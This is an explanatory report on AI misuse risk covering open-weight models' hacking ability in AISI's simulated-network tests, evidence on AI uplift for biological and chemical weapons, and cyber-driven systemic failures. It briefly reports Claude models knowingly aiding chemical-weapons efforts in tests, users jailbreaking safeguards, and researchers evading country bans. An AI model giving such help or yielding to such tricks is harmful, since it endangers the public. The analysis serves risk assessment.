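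On December 3, 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. These estimates use different tests, but they would vary even if they used the same one, because the gap drops suddenly when a strong open-weight model appears and then grows steadily until the next. A measurement taken just after a release therefore makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are on average.

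The lag of a few months also applies only to people who can run the largest models or pay someone else to run them. People with a good home computer wait somewhat longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year of their release.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. AISI's July report left open whether open-weight models would make the same jump after the usual delay. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released that month, fell well short.

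Its successor did much better. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new simulated networks. No open-weight model had reached that level before. Moonshot had offered the model as a service in October and published its weights in November.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI gave both models the same standard security-testing tools and a budget of 200 million tokens per attempt, with no internet access. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot supplies it.

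The first network, "Doing Life", imitates a small company that has followed basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The model starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and reached step 20 on average, while Mythos 5 finished in 2 of 10 and reached step 19. In the advanced version, the model starts outside the network without any passwords, and the only way in is a vulnerable website. Kimi succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts, while Mythos 5 never succeeded but got as far as step 21.

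"Zero Energy", the hardest network, has no deliberately planted weaknesses, and a security review had found no way through it. Both models failed in all 12 of their attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into it, so by the time Kimi caught up with Mythos 5, the best models could already do more.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two. A success rate of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and 2 in 10 with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. AISI concluded only that the models were "comparable", and the result supports that.

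Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. AISI gave no equivalent figure for Mythos 5. An attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. If those cost as much as the successes, the average cost per success on the basic network, including failures, was about $140, which is still far less than the wages of a skilled human intruder.

Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, so the testers had no safeguards to get round. A criminal who rented Kimi would therefore get the same model that AISI tested, while one who managed to get a Mythos 5 account would face the safeguards that AISI had turned off. Moonshot said in October that it had cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Outsiders can't tell how much that achieved without a test of the model before the cut, but the version AISI tested was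 evidently still good at hacking.

### What a simulated network can show

Unlike exam-style questions about security, these tests show that a model can plan a long attack, notice when something has failed, try another approach and keep going without human help. The tests are also repeatable, so they can be used to compare models with each other and over time.

The tests' main omission is that the networks had no security staff or automated defences hunting for the intruder, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. To illustrate with an invented figure, if defenders had a 10% chance of noticing the intruder at each step, a 23-step attack would go undetected only about 9% of the time, even if the model made no technical mistakes. The two "Doing Life" networks also contained a deliberately planted attack path, and none of the three networks included the cloud services that many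 companies now depend on. AISI did not test other skills, such as developing new attacks from software flaws, so it is unclear whether the weakness it found in Kimi K3 in July persists in K3.1 Pro.

AISI cautioned that success on these networks does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended one. But many small organisations have antivirus software and nobody watching the alerts, so "Doing Life" may be a realistic model of their networks.

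### The lag as time to prepare

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, notes that new capabilities usually appear first in a few very expensive models, and that the cost of matching them then falls until many people can have them. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and proposes using it to make society harder to harm. She prefers this to trying to stop the spread permanently, which she argues would require increasingly intrusive control over computing.

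AISI likewise regards the gap as advance notice of when frontier abilities will be available without a closed developer's protections. For Mythos 5, the notice lasted about five months, from June until Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that during 2027 open-weight models will reach today's closed frontier, which includes models that can break into "Zero Energy".

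A buffer helps only if defenders can finish their work before it ends. Five months may be plenty for a software company to find and fix flaws in its own product, but it is very short for a hospital that has to replace equipment its manufacturer no longer updates. In many fields, defenders also need the frontier model itself, or at least a reliable account of what it can do, before they know what to prepare for. A company that kept a dangerous capability secret would therefore shorten everyone else's buffer, even if its rivals took just as long to catch up.

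Preparing can also get harder for defenders even if the lag stays the same length. AISI found that the lag had "broadly held" between July and December, but the capability that arrived at the end of it was much greater because closed models had improved sharply in the spring. Defenders had about five months to prepare for that improvement, compared with six to ten months for smaller ones through most of 2025.

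### The case for open weights

The spread of models also has large benefits. Some research requires the weights because it involves looking inside a model or altering it, and AISI's own transparency team depends on open-weight models for part of its safety work. Outsiders can also use the weights to check a developer's assurances.

Privacy is a practical reason to use an open-weight model. A hospital or a law firm can run one on its own computers, so that patients' records or clients' secrets never reach an AI company. It can also keep using the same model, because no supplier can change or withdraw it. The American order that cut foreigners off from Mythos in June looks like a safety measure from Washington, but a company in Brussels or São Paulo might see it as a good reason never to depend on an American model.

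Open models also put pressure on prices. AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, on tasks that both models always solved. There is less evidence of wider economic benefits. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that studies of open-weight AI are scarce and rely on related findings, such as an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run.

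The most fundamental argument is that if only a few companies and their governments hold the most capable models, they decide who may use them and for what, and nobody else has the means to resist a bad decision. Concentration also means that a single flaw or outage can affect thousands of organisations that rely on the same closed model. A variety of models would limit the damage.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, the main public library of open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach that involved OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and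 a hospital cannot. Who is right depends on how fast defences spread compared with attacks, which probably varies by type of organisation.

### Risk compared with what

In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that much of the debate over open models failed to establish marginal risk, the risk these models add to what other tools already make possible. They proposed that anyone who claims a danger should identify the threat, describe the risk and defences that exist without open models, give evidence of how much risk open models add, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties. Most of the studies they then assessed had skipped some of these steps. For many kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, the evidence was too thin to show that open models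 had increased the risk.

That was a fair assessment of the models of 2023, which could not have carried out a 23-step attack on their own. The test is still useful, but its results become outdated as models improve.

It also has a weakness that appears only over a series of releases. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the danger was not "substantially" greater than that of existing models. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline keeps rising. If ten companies in turn each release a model that raises the risk by 5% over its previous level, each can truthfully call its contribution small, but together they raise the risk by 63%. California's law avoids this problem by leaving other AI models out of the baseline. The problem is still difficult because any single developer can fairly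 reply that withholding its model would achieve little if an equivalent is already free to download.

### Has the predicted harm arrived?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if the model reached criminals or hostile states. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher and prominent advocate of open models, replied in early autumn that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, that its weights had been public for more than a month, and that little had visibly changed. He wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April.

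After "Black October", a run of disclosures of critical software flaws, Lambert largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for the expensive, forced change he now expected in how the industry maintains its software. He gave more credit to those who had predicted instability rather than collapse. He also stressed that finding a flaw is one step among several, since an attacker still has to lure victims and find a way to profit from them.

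Lambert deserves credit for making a testable prediction, but the evidence he had in October was weaker than he assumed. Epoch estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on cyber ability, which would put it at or somewhat below the level of Mythos Preview. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests became downloadable only in November, after he wrote. A few quiet weeks are also weak evidence about slow harms, because criminals need time to build a new tool into their operations. But anyone who expected a model of roughly this strength to cause immediate catastrophe has to explain why it did not.

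### Release in stages

Özcan and colleagues propose stricter release conditions as models become more capable, instead of a single choice between open and closed. Developers would have to show that a release is safe under present circumstances. Most models would remain open, but the weights of the most dangerous might go only to verified users with an approved purpose, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases. Because the test refers to present circumstances, a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once hospitals and power companies have improved their security.

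Even if a developer shares a model's weights only with verified laboratories, a laboratory can lose the file, and each additional recipient gives thieves another target. Letting researchers work on a model that stays on the developer's servers would be safer, but they would give up much of the privacy and independence that make open weights attractive.

The larger difficulty is getting developers to agree on a common standard. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. One cautious developer cannot delay the spread of a capability for long if several others can match it. A common standard would therefore have to include the Chinese companies, which have made most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

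Testing before release is at least feasible. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, 2026, days before Moonshot planned to release its weights. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November, so in between it could still have decided not to release them. AISI published its results on December 8, when the weights were already public.

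## AI assistance with biological and chemical weapons

AISI could measure Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by letting it attack a simulated network, but nobody can test help with biological weapons so directly. A chatbot can't do the physical work, so the result depends on the person using it, and no responsible researcher would let that person make a weapon. Researchers instead study parts of the process, usually with harmless substitutes. Much of the disagreement about this danger is over how well results on those parts predict whether someone could complete the whole process.

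### What uplift means

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using AI:

Uplift = P(success with AI and all other tools) − P(success with all other tools)

Researchers measure uplift from AI against what people can do with other tools, which normally include the internet. Because people learn from a first attempt, researchers randomly assign them to work with or without AI and compare the two groups' success rates. Many report the ratio of the two rates instead of the difference, and a ratio can sound alarming when both rates are tiny. For example, if AI raised an amateur's chance of success from one in a million to five in a million, the uplift would be fivefold, but the amateur would still almost certainly fail.

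*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that research on human performance uses "uplift" for any measurable improvement from AI, while AI safety researchers focus on gains that may create or increase risk. A trial can therefore find uplift in a laboratory skill without showing that anyone has become more dangerous.

Uplift differs from both access to information and a model's score on a knowledge test. A model can provide uplift even if all its information is already on the internet, because it may find the right page in seconds or catch a mistake in the user's plan. High test scores don't guarantee uplift, since a user may not know what to ask or may be unable to tell a good answer from a bad one.

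### Five premises

The usual threat model for biological weapons needs all of the following to be true:

1. Some people want to cause mass casualties.
2. Lack of expertise is what stops them.
3. AI supplies enough of the missing expertise.
4. Neither the difficulty of getting materials nor screening by suppliers stops them.
5. The resulting attack kills very many people.

A few people have wanted to kill large numbers of others, but most of them have chosen guns or bombs, which are more reliable than biological or chemical weapons.

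Expertise is scarce. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. If one person in a million is undeterrable, as Bostrom guesses, a group that small probably contains no attacker, but tens of millions of people with AI's help would contain some. But scarcity doesn't prove that expertise is the only obstacle, or even the main one for any particular group.

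There is less public evidence about access to materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check the order and the customer, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has pointed out that some do not, because the law did not require it. The trials described below supplied the materials, so they do not test whether people could obtain them.

Even if someone produces a biological agent, the death toll may be low if they release it badly, it spreads poorly, or health services contain it.

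Peppin and colleagues, who work at universities, research institutes and AI companies, criticized researchers for focusing on whether models provide information and hardly examining how this changes the chance that someone completes all the steps needed for an attack. This criticism is still largely justified.

### Aum Shinrikyo as a test case

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, wanted to kill people and had money, its own buildings, trained scientists and years in which the police mostly left it alone. It tried biological weapons several times, and as far as anyone knows those attempts hurt nobody. The Tokyo attack killed far fewer people than might be expected from a group with those resources.

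One reading is that Aum lacked good advice. Its scientists were working outside their fields and could not easily ask an outside specialist why something had failed. A capable model could have answered their questions at any hour, without the cult having to convert an expert first.

The other reading is that Aum already had plenty of written information but failed at the practical work of making and delivering weapons. It did this work in secret, sometimes in a hurry, and under a leader whom few followers dared to contradict. A chatbot cannot give people manual skill or years of practice, and good advice is of little use to an organisation that punishes members for reporting bad news.

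A single historical case fits both readings, but they make different predictions. If advice is the main thing missing, people with a good model should do much better in a laboratory than similar people without one.

### Planning and knowledge

The earliest studies had volunteers plan attacks on paper. In 2023 three small groups of students without scientific training questioned chatbots, and the researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. The study had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND, an American research institute, included such a group in a 2024 study of 45 participants and found no significant difference between those with and without chatbots. OpenAI also found no significant difference in a study of 100 participants, half of whom had doctorates in biology. Based on this evidence, Peppin and colleagues judged in December 2024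 that current models posed no immediate risk, but that later ones might.

Models then improved quickly. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains practical questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a newer AI model. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI models. On a related test about human pathogens, all 13 models in the Beam report scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for human experts.

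The experts' low scores partly reflect the format. Many questions require picking every correct statement from a list, with no partial credit. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. So the tests show that models are better than specialists at a hard written exam about practical work, but virologists don't do that work under exam conditions.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices solve biology problems. It gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology a range of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models and others only the internet. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them 5.1%, and experts without AI 22.2%. Novices with models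 outscored the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

Overall, accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times greater accuracy, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, repeats the figure, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The effect is still large, unlike the null results of 2024.

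Two other findings make it harder to interpret. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice. On one long virology problem, where everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, the group with models did no better than the group without (53% against 58%). Zhang and colleagues suspect that much of the models' usual advantage came from finding the right source, although mistakes in how they ran that task make the result less reliable.

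### The laboratory trial

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that Active Site, a non-profit, ran in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus, using a harmless virus. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

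Four of the 77 people with access to AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the actual rates, they calculate, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in an unplanned analysis, and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. These results suggest that the models of that summer are likely to have given a modest benefit and unlikely to have given a very large one.

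Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with access to models became somewhat less confident in them, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

The setting was easier than an attacker's in some ways. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and never required anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But participants also worked under limits that a determined group would not accept. They had only 39 sessions of four hours each, couldn't study at home and couldn't ask another person for help.

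*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by RAND and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, re-examined the participants' notebooks and chat records for a task that begins with a planning decision made entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as getting this first part right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded at the practical part, a success rate of about 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

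Poor practical skill was thus only part of the problem. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful at the bench. It also covers only one of several tasks. But the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring explanation of the trial, that the models had already done all they could and novices lacked only practical skill.

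### The tacit-knowledge objection

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through experience and find hard to write down. Critics of the threat model argue that biology depends on it, so a chatbot can't turn an amateur into a competent virologist. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, describe a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that offers limited support for this view. Ten employees without laboratory experience tried a routine, harmless procedure, and those with ChatGPT did not do significantly better than those without it, though the sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

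Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers three very different things: expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't, bodily skill such as a steady hand, and knowledge that a team holds in common. Basic manual techniques take days to learn under supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They think the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills, which thousands of school and university students learn every year.

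Active Site's results support each side on a different point. More than half of the novices who had only the internet kept cells healthy in culture, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. This is good evidence for Jia and colleagues' position. But only about one person in seventeen across both groups completed the core sequence, even with the laboratory and materials provided.

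Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also think safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make a bomb. His case shows that a determined amateur can succeed alone, but it is little evidence of how often amateurs succeed, because people who tried and gave up rarely become case studies. Work with explosives can also go wrong in different ways from work with living agents.

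The objection is strongest when applied to organisation, because a model can explain a technique but can't make a dozen frightened conspirators be honest with each other about their failures. It is weakest on troubleshooting, which critics used to count as the deepest kind of expertise and which the Virology Capabilities Test measures.

Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask sharper questions and recognise a bad answer. Aum's members were closer to this group than to Active Site's volunteers. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial of trained biologists with and without AI. But in a trial of planning tasks that Anthropic ran around the release of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates scored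 0.64 with a model's help and 0.37 with the internet alone, although assessors judged none of the plans fully workable.

### Chemical weapons and specialised tools

There is much less public evidence on chemical weapons. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had sometimes knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons "in small ways" when operating a computer in tests, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This shows that the models' refusals were unreliable in that setting, but not how useful their help would have been.

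Chemical agents do not reproduce, so the harm from each release is limited by how much an attacker can make and spread. Reaching Bostrom's threshold for devastation with them would take an industrial-scale effort, so chemical weapons are more a danger to a city than to civilisation.

The concern extends beyond chatbots to the specialised AI programs that scientists use to design molecules and proteins. In a much-cited demonstration, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 in six hours. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes this demonstration but also reports that quite a few scientists consider existing precautions sufficient. A list of molecules is still far from a weapon, because someone must work out which ones can be made and then make them. In 2024, Peppin and colleagues found that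 the equivalent programs for biology were brittle and that their predictions often failed outside the computer.

### Why developers tightened their safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3, which has stricter protections than its earlier models had. Zhang and colleagues report that this decision was based partly on trials in which AI notably improved novices' planning for how to acquire a biological weapon. The protections Anthropic lists for this level include automatic filters that check conversations as they happen, later monitoring, limits on access and better security for the model's weights.

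*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, says that tests had clearly shown the company's 2025 models to be well short of being able to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. For its current models, "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic therefore gave Claude Fable 5 safeguards that restrict a wide range of biological research with both peaceful and harmful uses.

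Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out the danger, though it does not claim to have demonstrated it. Waiting for a demonstration would be hard to justify, since it might take the form of an epidemic. But the restrictions also block scientists who are working on vaccines and treatments.

According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's risk assessments, the company thinks Claude Mythos Preview has probably crossed its threshold for significantly helping people with a basic technical education to make and use known weapons. Yet it rates the catastrophic risk as "very low but not negligible". These judgments are compatible because the threshold concerns only what the model could contribute, while the risk also depends on safeguards, materials and the number of people who would try. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of biological safeguards in 2026, was less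 worried about capability as well, telling Axios in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

### What Anthropic saw on its own platform

The September threat report also describes five cases in which researchers used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it was the first company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries.

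All five cases involved working scientists, some in state-supported programmes, who had got round Anthropic's ban on users in their countries. One spent weeks planning work on a dangerous virus. Filters on the stronger models limited this researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, and the company judged that these gave mostly clerical help. In two cases involving toxins, the filters let nearly everything through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from recreating known weapons. The company concluded that filters alone cannot separate harmful from beneficial research at this level, and that it should offer its models' strongest biological capabilities only to verified users.

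The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* calls the cases "potential plots", but Anthropic does not assert that any of the scientists intended harm or take the cases as a sign of imminent attacks. It searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

None of the five cases involves the kind of amateur that most uplift research studies. If they point to a danger, it is that AI speeds up work by governments and trained specialists, who already have laboratories, materials and colleagues. Because they need less help, a modest uplift could matter more to them. But most governments have reasons not to start an epidemic that might reach their own population.

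### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

No experiment covers the whole chain, so any estimate of the overall probability relies on judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from July 2025, is the largest attempt to collect such judgements. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how their answers would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

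In a 2025 Forecasting Research Institute study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

A later survey suggests that the risk was not yet 1.5% a year. Months after o3's result, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters about Active Site's trial and about a similar outbreak, either deliberate or accidental. The median forecast of such an outbreak for 2028 was still 0.3%. The comparison is rough because the forecasters were mostly different people. But an expert who expects a milestone in the 2030s probably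 also expects AI to have advanced in many other ways by then, so reaching it early, without those other advances, is a weaker sign of danger.

The same forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with models to complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual share. Virologists were the least accurate, expecting 40%. Experts had expected models to take longer to pass written tests, and they overestimated how much models that could pass them would help a beginner in the lab. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

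| What forecasters assumed | Survey | Median risk in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team on the virology test | Forecasting Research Institute | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | Forecasting Research Institute | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards and screening | Forecasting Research Institute | 0.4% |
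| Active Site's actual result | Parry and colleagues | 0.2% |
| A repeat trial finds 25% success with models, 5% without | Parry and colleagues | 0.7% |

The forecasters behind these medians disagreed widely. In the later survey, before the trial's results were known, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

Experts estimated that three measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the extra risk from an AI that enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. These were a requirement to keep the weights of frontier models private, protection against users who trick models into ignoring their safeguards, and a legal duty on DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The first two depend on developers keeping control of their models. Once an open-weight model reached the same ability, most of the protection would have to come from screening.

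## Cyberattacks and the failure of systems that everyone shares

Unlike a pathogen, a cyberattack almost never kills anyone directly. If people die, it is usually because the attack has stopped a hospital, a power grid or some other service they needed. The danger therefore depends on systemic harm, meaning harm that spreads through systems many people rely on.

Systemic harm spreads in two ways. In a cascade, one failure causes the next. In a common-mode failure, many systems share the same flaw, so they can fail at once even if none of them affects the others.

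### Cascades and common-mode failures

The North American blackout of August 14, 2003, began when power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. A software fault had silenced the alarms in the local utility's control room, so the operators did not react in time. The electricity shifted to other lines, which then overloaded. By the evening, this cascade had cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

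A simple model shows why cascades are hard to predict. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure leads to 1/(1 − R) failures in total, which is 2 when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the cascade may go on until someone isolates the affected part or there is little left to fail. A fairly small increase in how much a network's parts depend on each other can therefore make it much more fragile.

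The best-documented recent failure of a widely shared system was an accident. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and the insurance firm Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion. The crashed computers made up less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was so great because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks and hospitals.

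Common-mode failures also make backups less useful. Suppose a hospital has two computer systems, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. Engineers often assume instead that some fraction β of failures comes from a shared cause:

P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²

If two systems each have a 1% chance of failing and their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01%. If only a tenth of failures have a shared cause, that chance rises to about 0.11%, eleven times as high. A second supplier helps only if its product doesn't contain the same flawed component.

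AI could itself become a shared component. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, points out that an AI system might make fewer mistakes than whatever it replaced but still cause larger accidents if many connected systems depend on it and all fail when it does.

### When an outage becomes lethal

*Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), by the health economists Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, estimates that ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays, and Medicare is the American insurance programme mainly for older people. Normally, about 3 in 100 Medicare patients admitted to hospital die during their stay. Among those already in hospital when an attack began, about 4 in 100 died.

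That range leaves out patients without Medicare, so the real total was probably higher. Even so, six years of attacks on American hospitals killed roughly as many Medicare patients as a single incident would have to kill to meet the threshold in California's law.

Individual deaths are hard to attribute to cyberattacks. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, forced the hospitals to postpone thousands of appointments. A year later King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test was one of several contributing factors.

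Losing electricity affects far more people at once. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) estimated that the 2003 blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City, although the official count at the time was six. The city's roughly eight million people were without power for about a day, so the rate was about 11 deaths per million people per day. At the same rate, a day without power across the whole United States would kill nearly 4,000 people, and a month would kill more than 100,000.

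The monthly figure is little more than an illustration. Deaths might slow as people adapted, or accelerate as fuel, medicine and clean water ran out. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, much of the island lacked power for months, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about half a year. The island had some three million people, so its rate of excess deaths was far below the New York rate, even though the storm also destroyed homes and roads.

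No known cyberattack has caused an outage that long. In December 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours. To kill many people, an attack would have to disable services that cannot easily replace one another, over a wide area, for longer than their backups last.

### How AI could get there

An attacker needs a software flaw and an exploit, which is a working way to use that flaw. In this threat model, AI makes both easier to obtain, and owners don't repair their systems fast enough to keep up. More people can then attack, including some who would target essential services. Their attacks hit a shared component or set off a cascade, so several services fail together and stay down.

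The evidence is strongest for the early steps toward a widespread failure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, already matches Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Nobody has shown that such a model could keep several essential services down for weeks.

Most attackers also have reasons to hold back. A ransomware gang wants a victim who can still pay, and a government that shut down a rival's power grid would risk a war. Neither reason would restrain somebody who wanted mass deaths, and a gang can misjudge how far its software will spread.

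In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, warned that AI models specialised for cyberattacks were only months away. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the alliance called for a response from whole organisations and from society at large. The agencies see intelligence that others do not, which gives their warning some weight but makes it hard to check. They were forecasting what models would be able to do, without estimating how many people would die.

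In February 2026, AISI put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks that AI can finish at 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. Over a year, tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the earlier rate and nearly six times as long at the newer one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a new trend.

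### Was Mythos overhyped?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on each skill separately.

Epoch combined the results of about fifteen tests of how well AI models exploit flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at an earlier version of Mythos Preview or at tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

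It is much less clear that Mythos Preview was a leap in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits through Project Glasswing for its partners to search their software with the model. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on using them.

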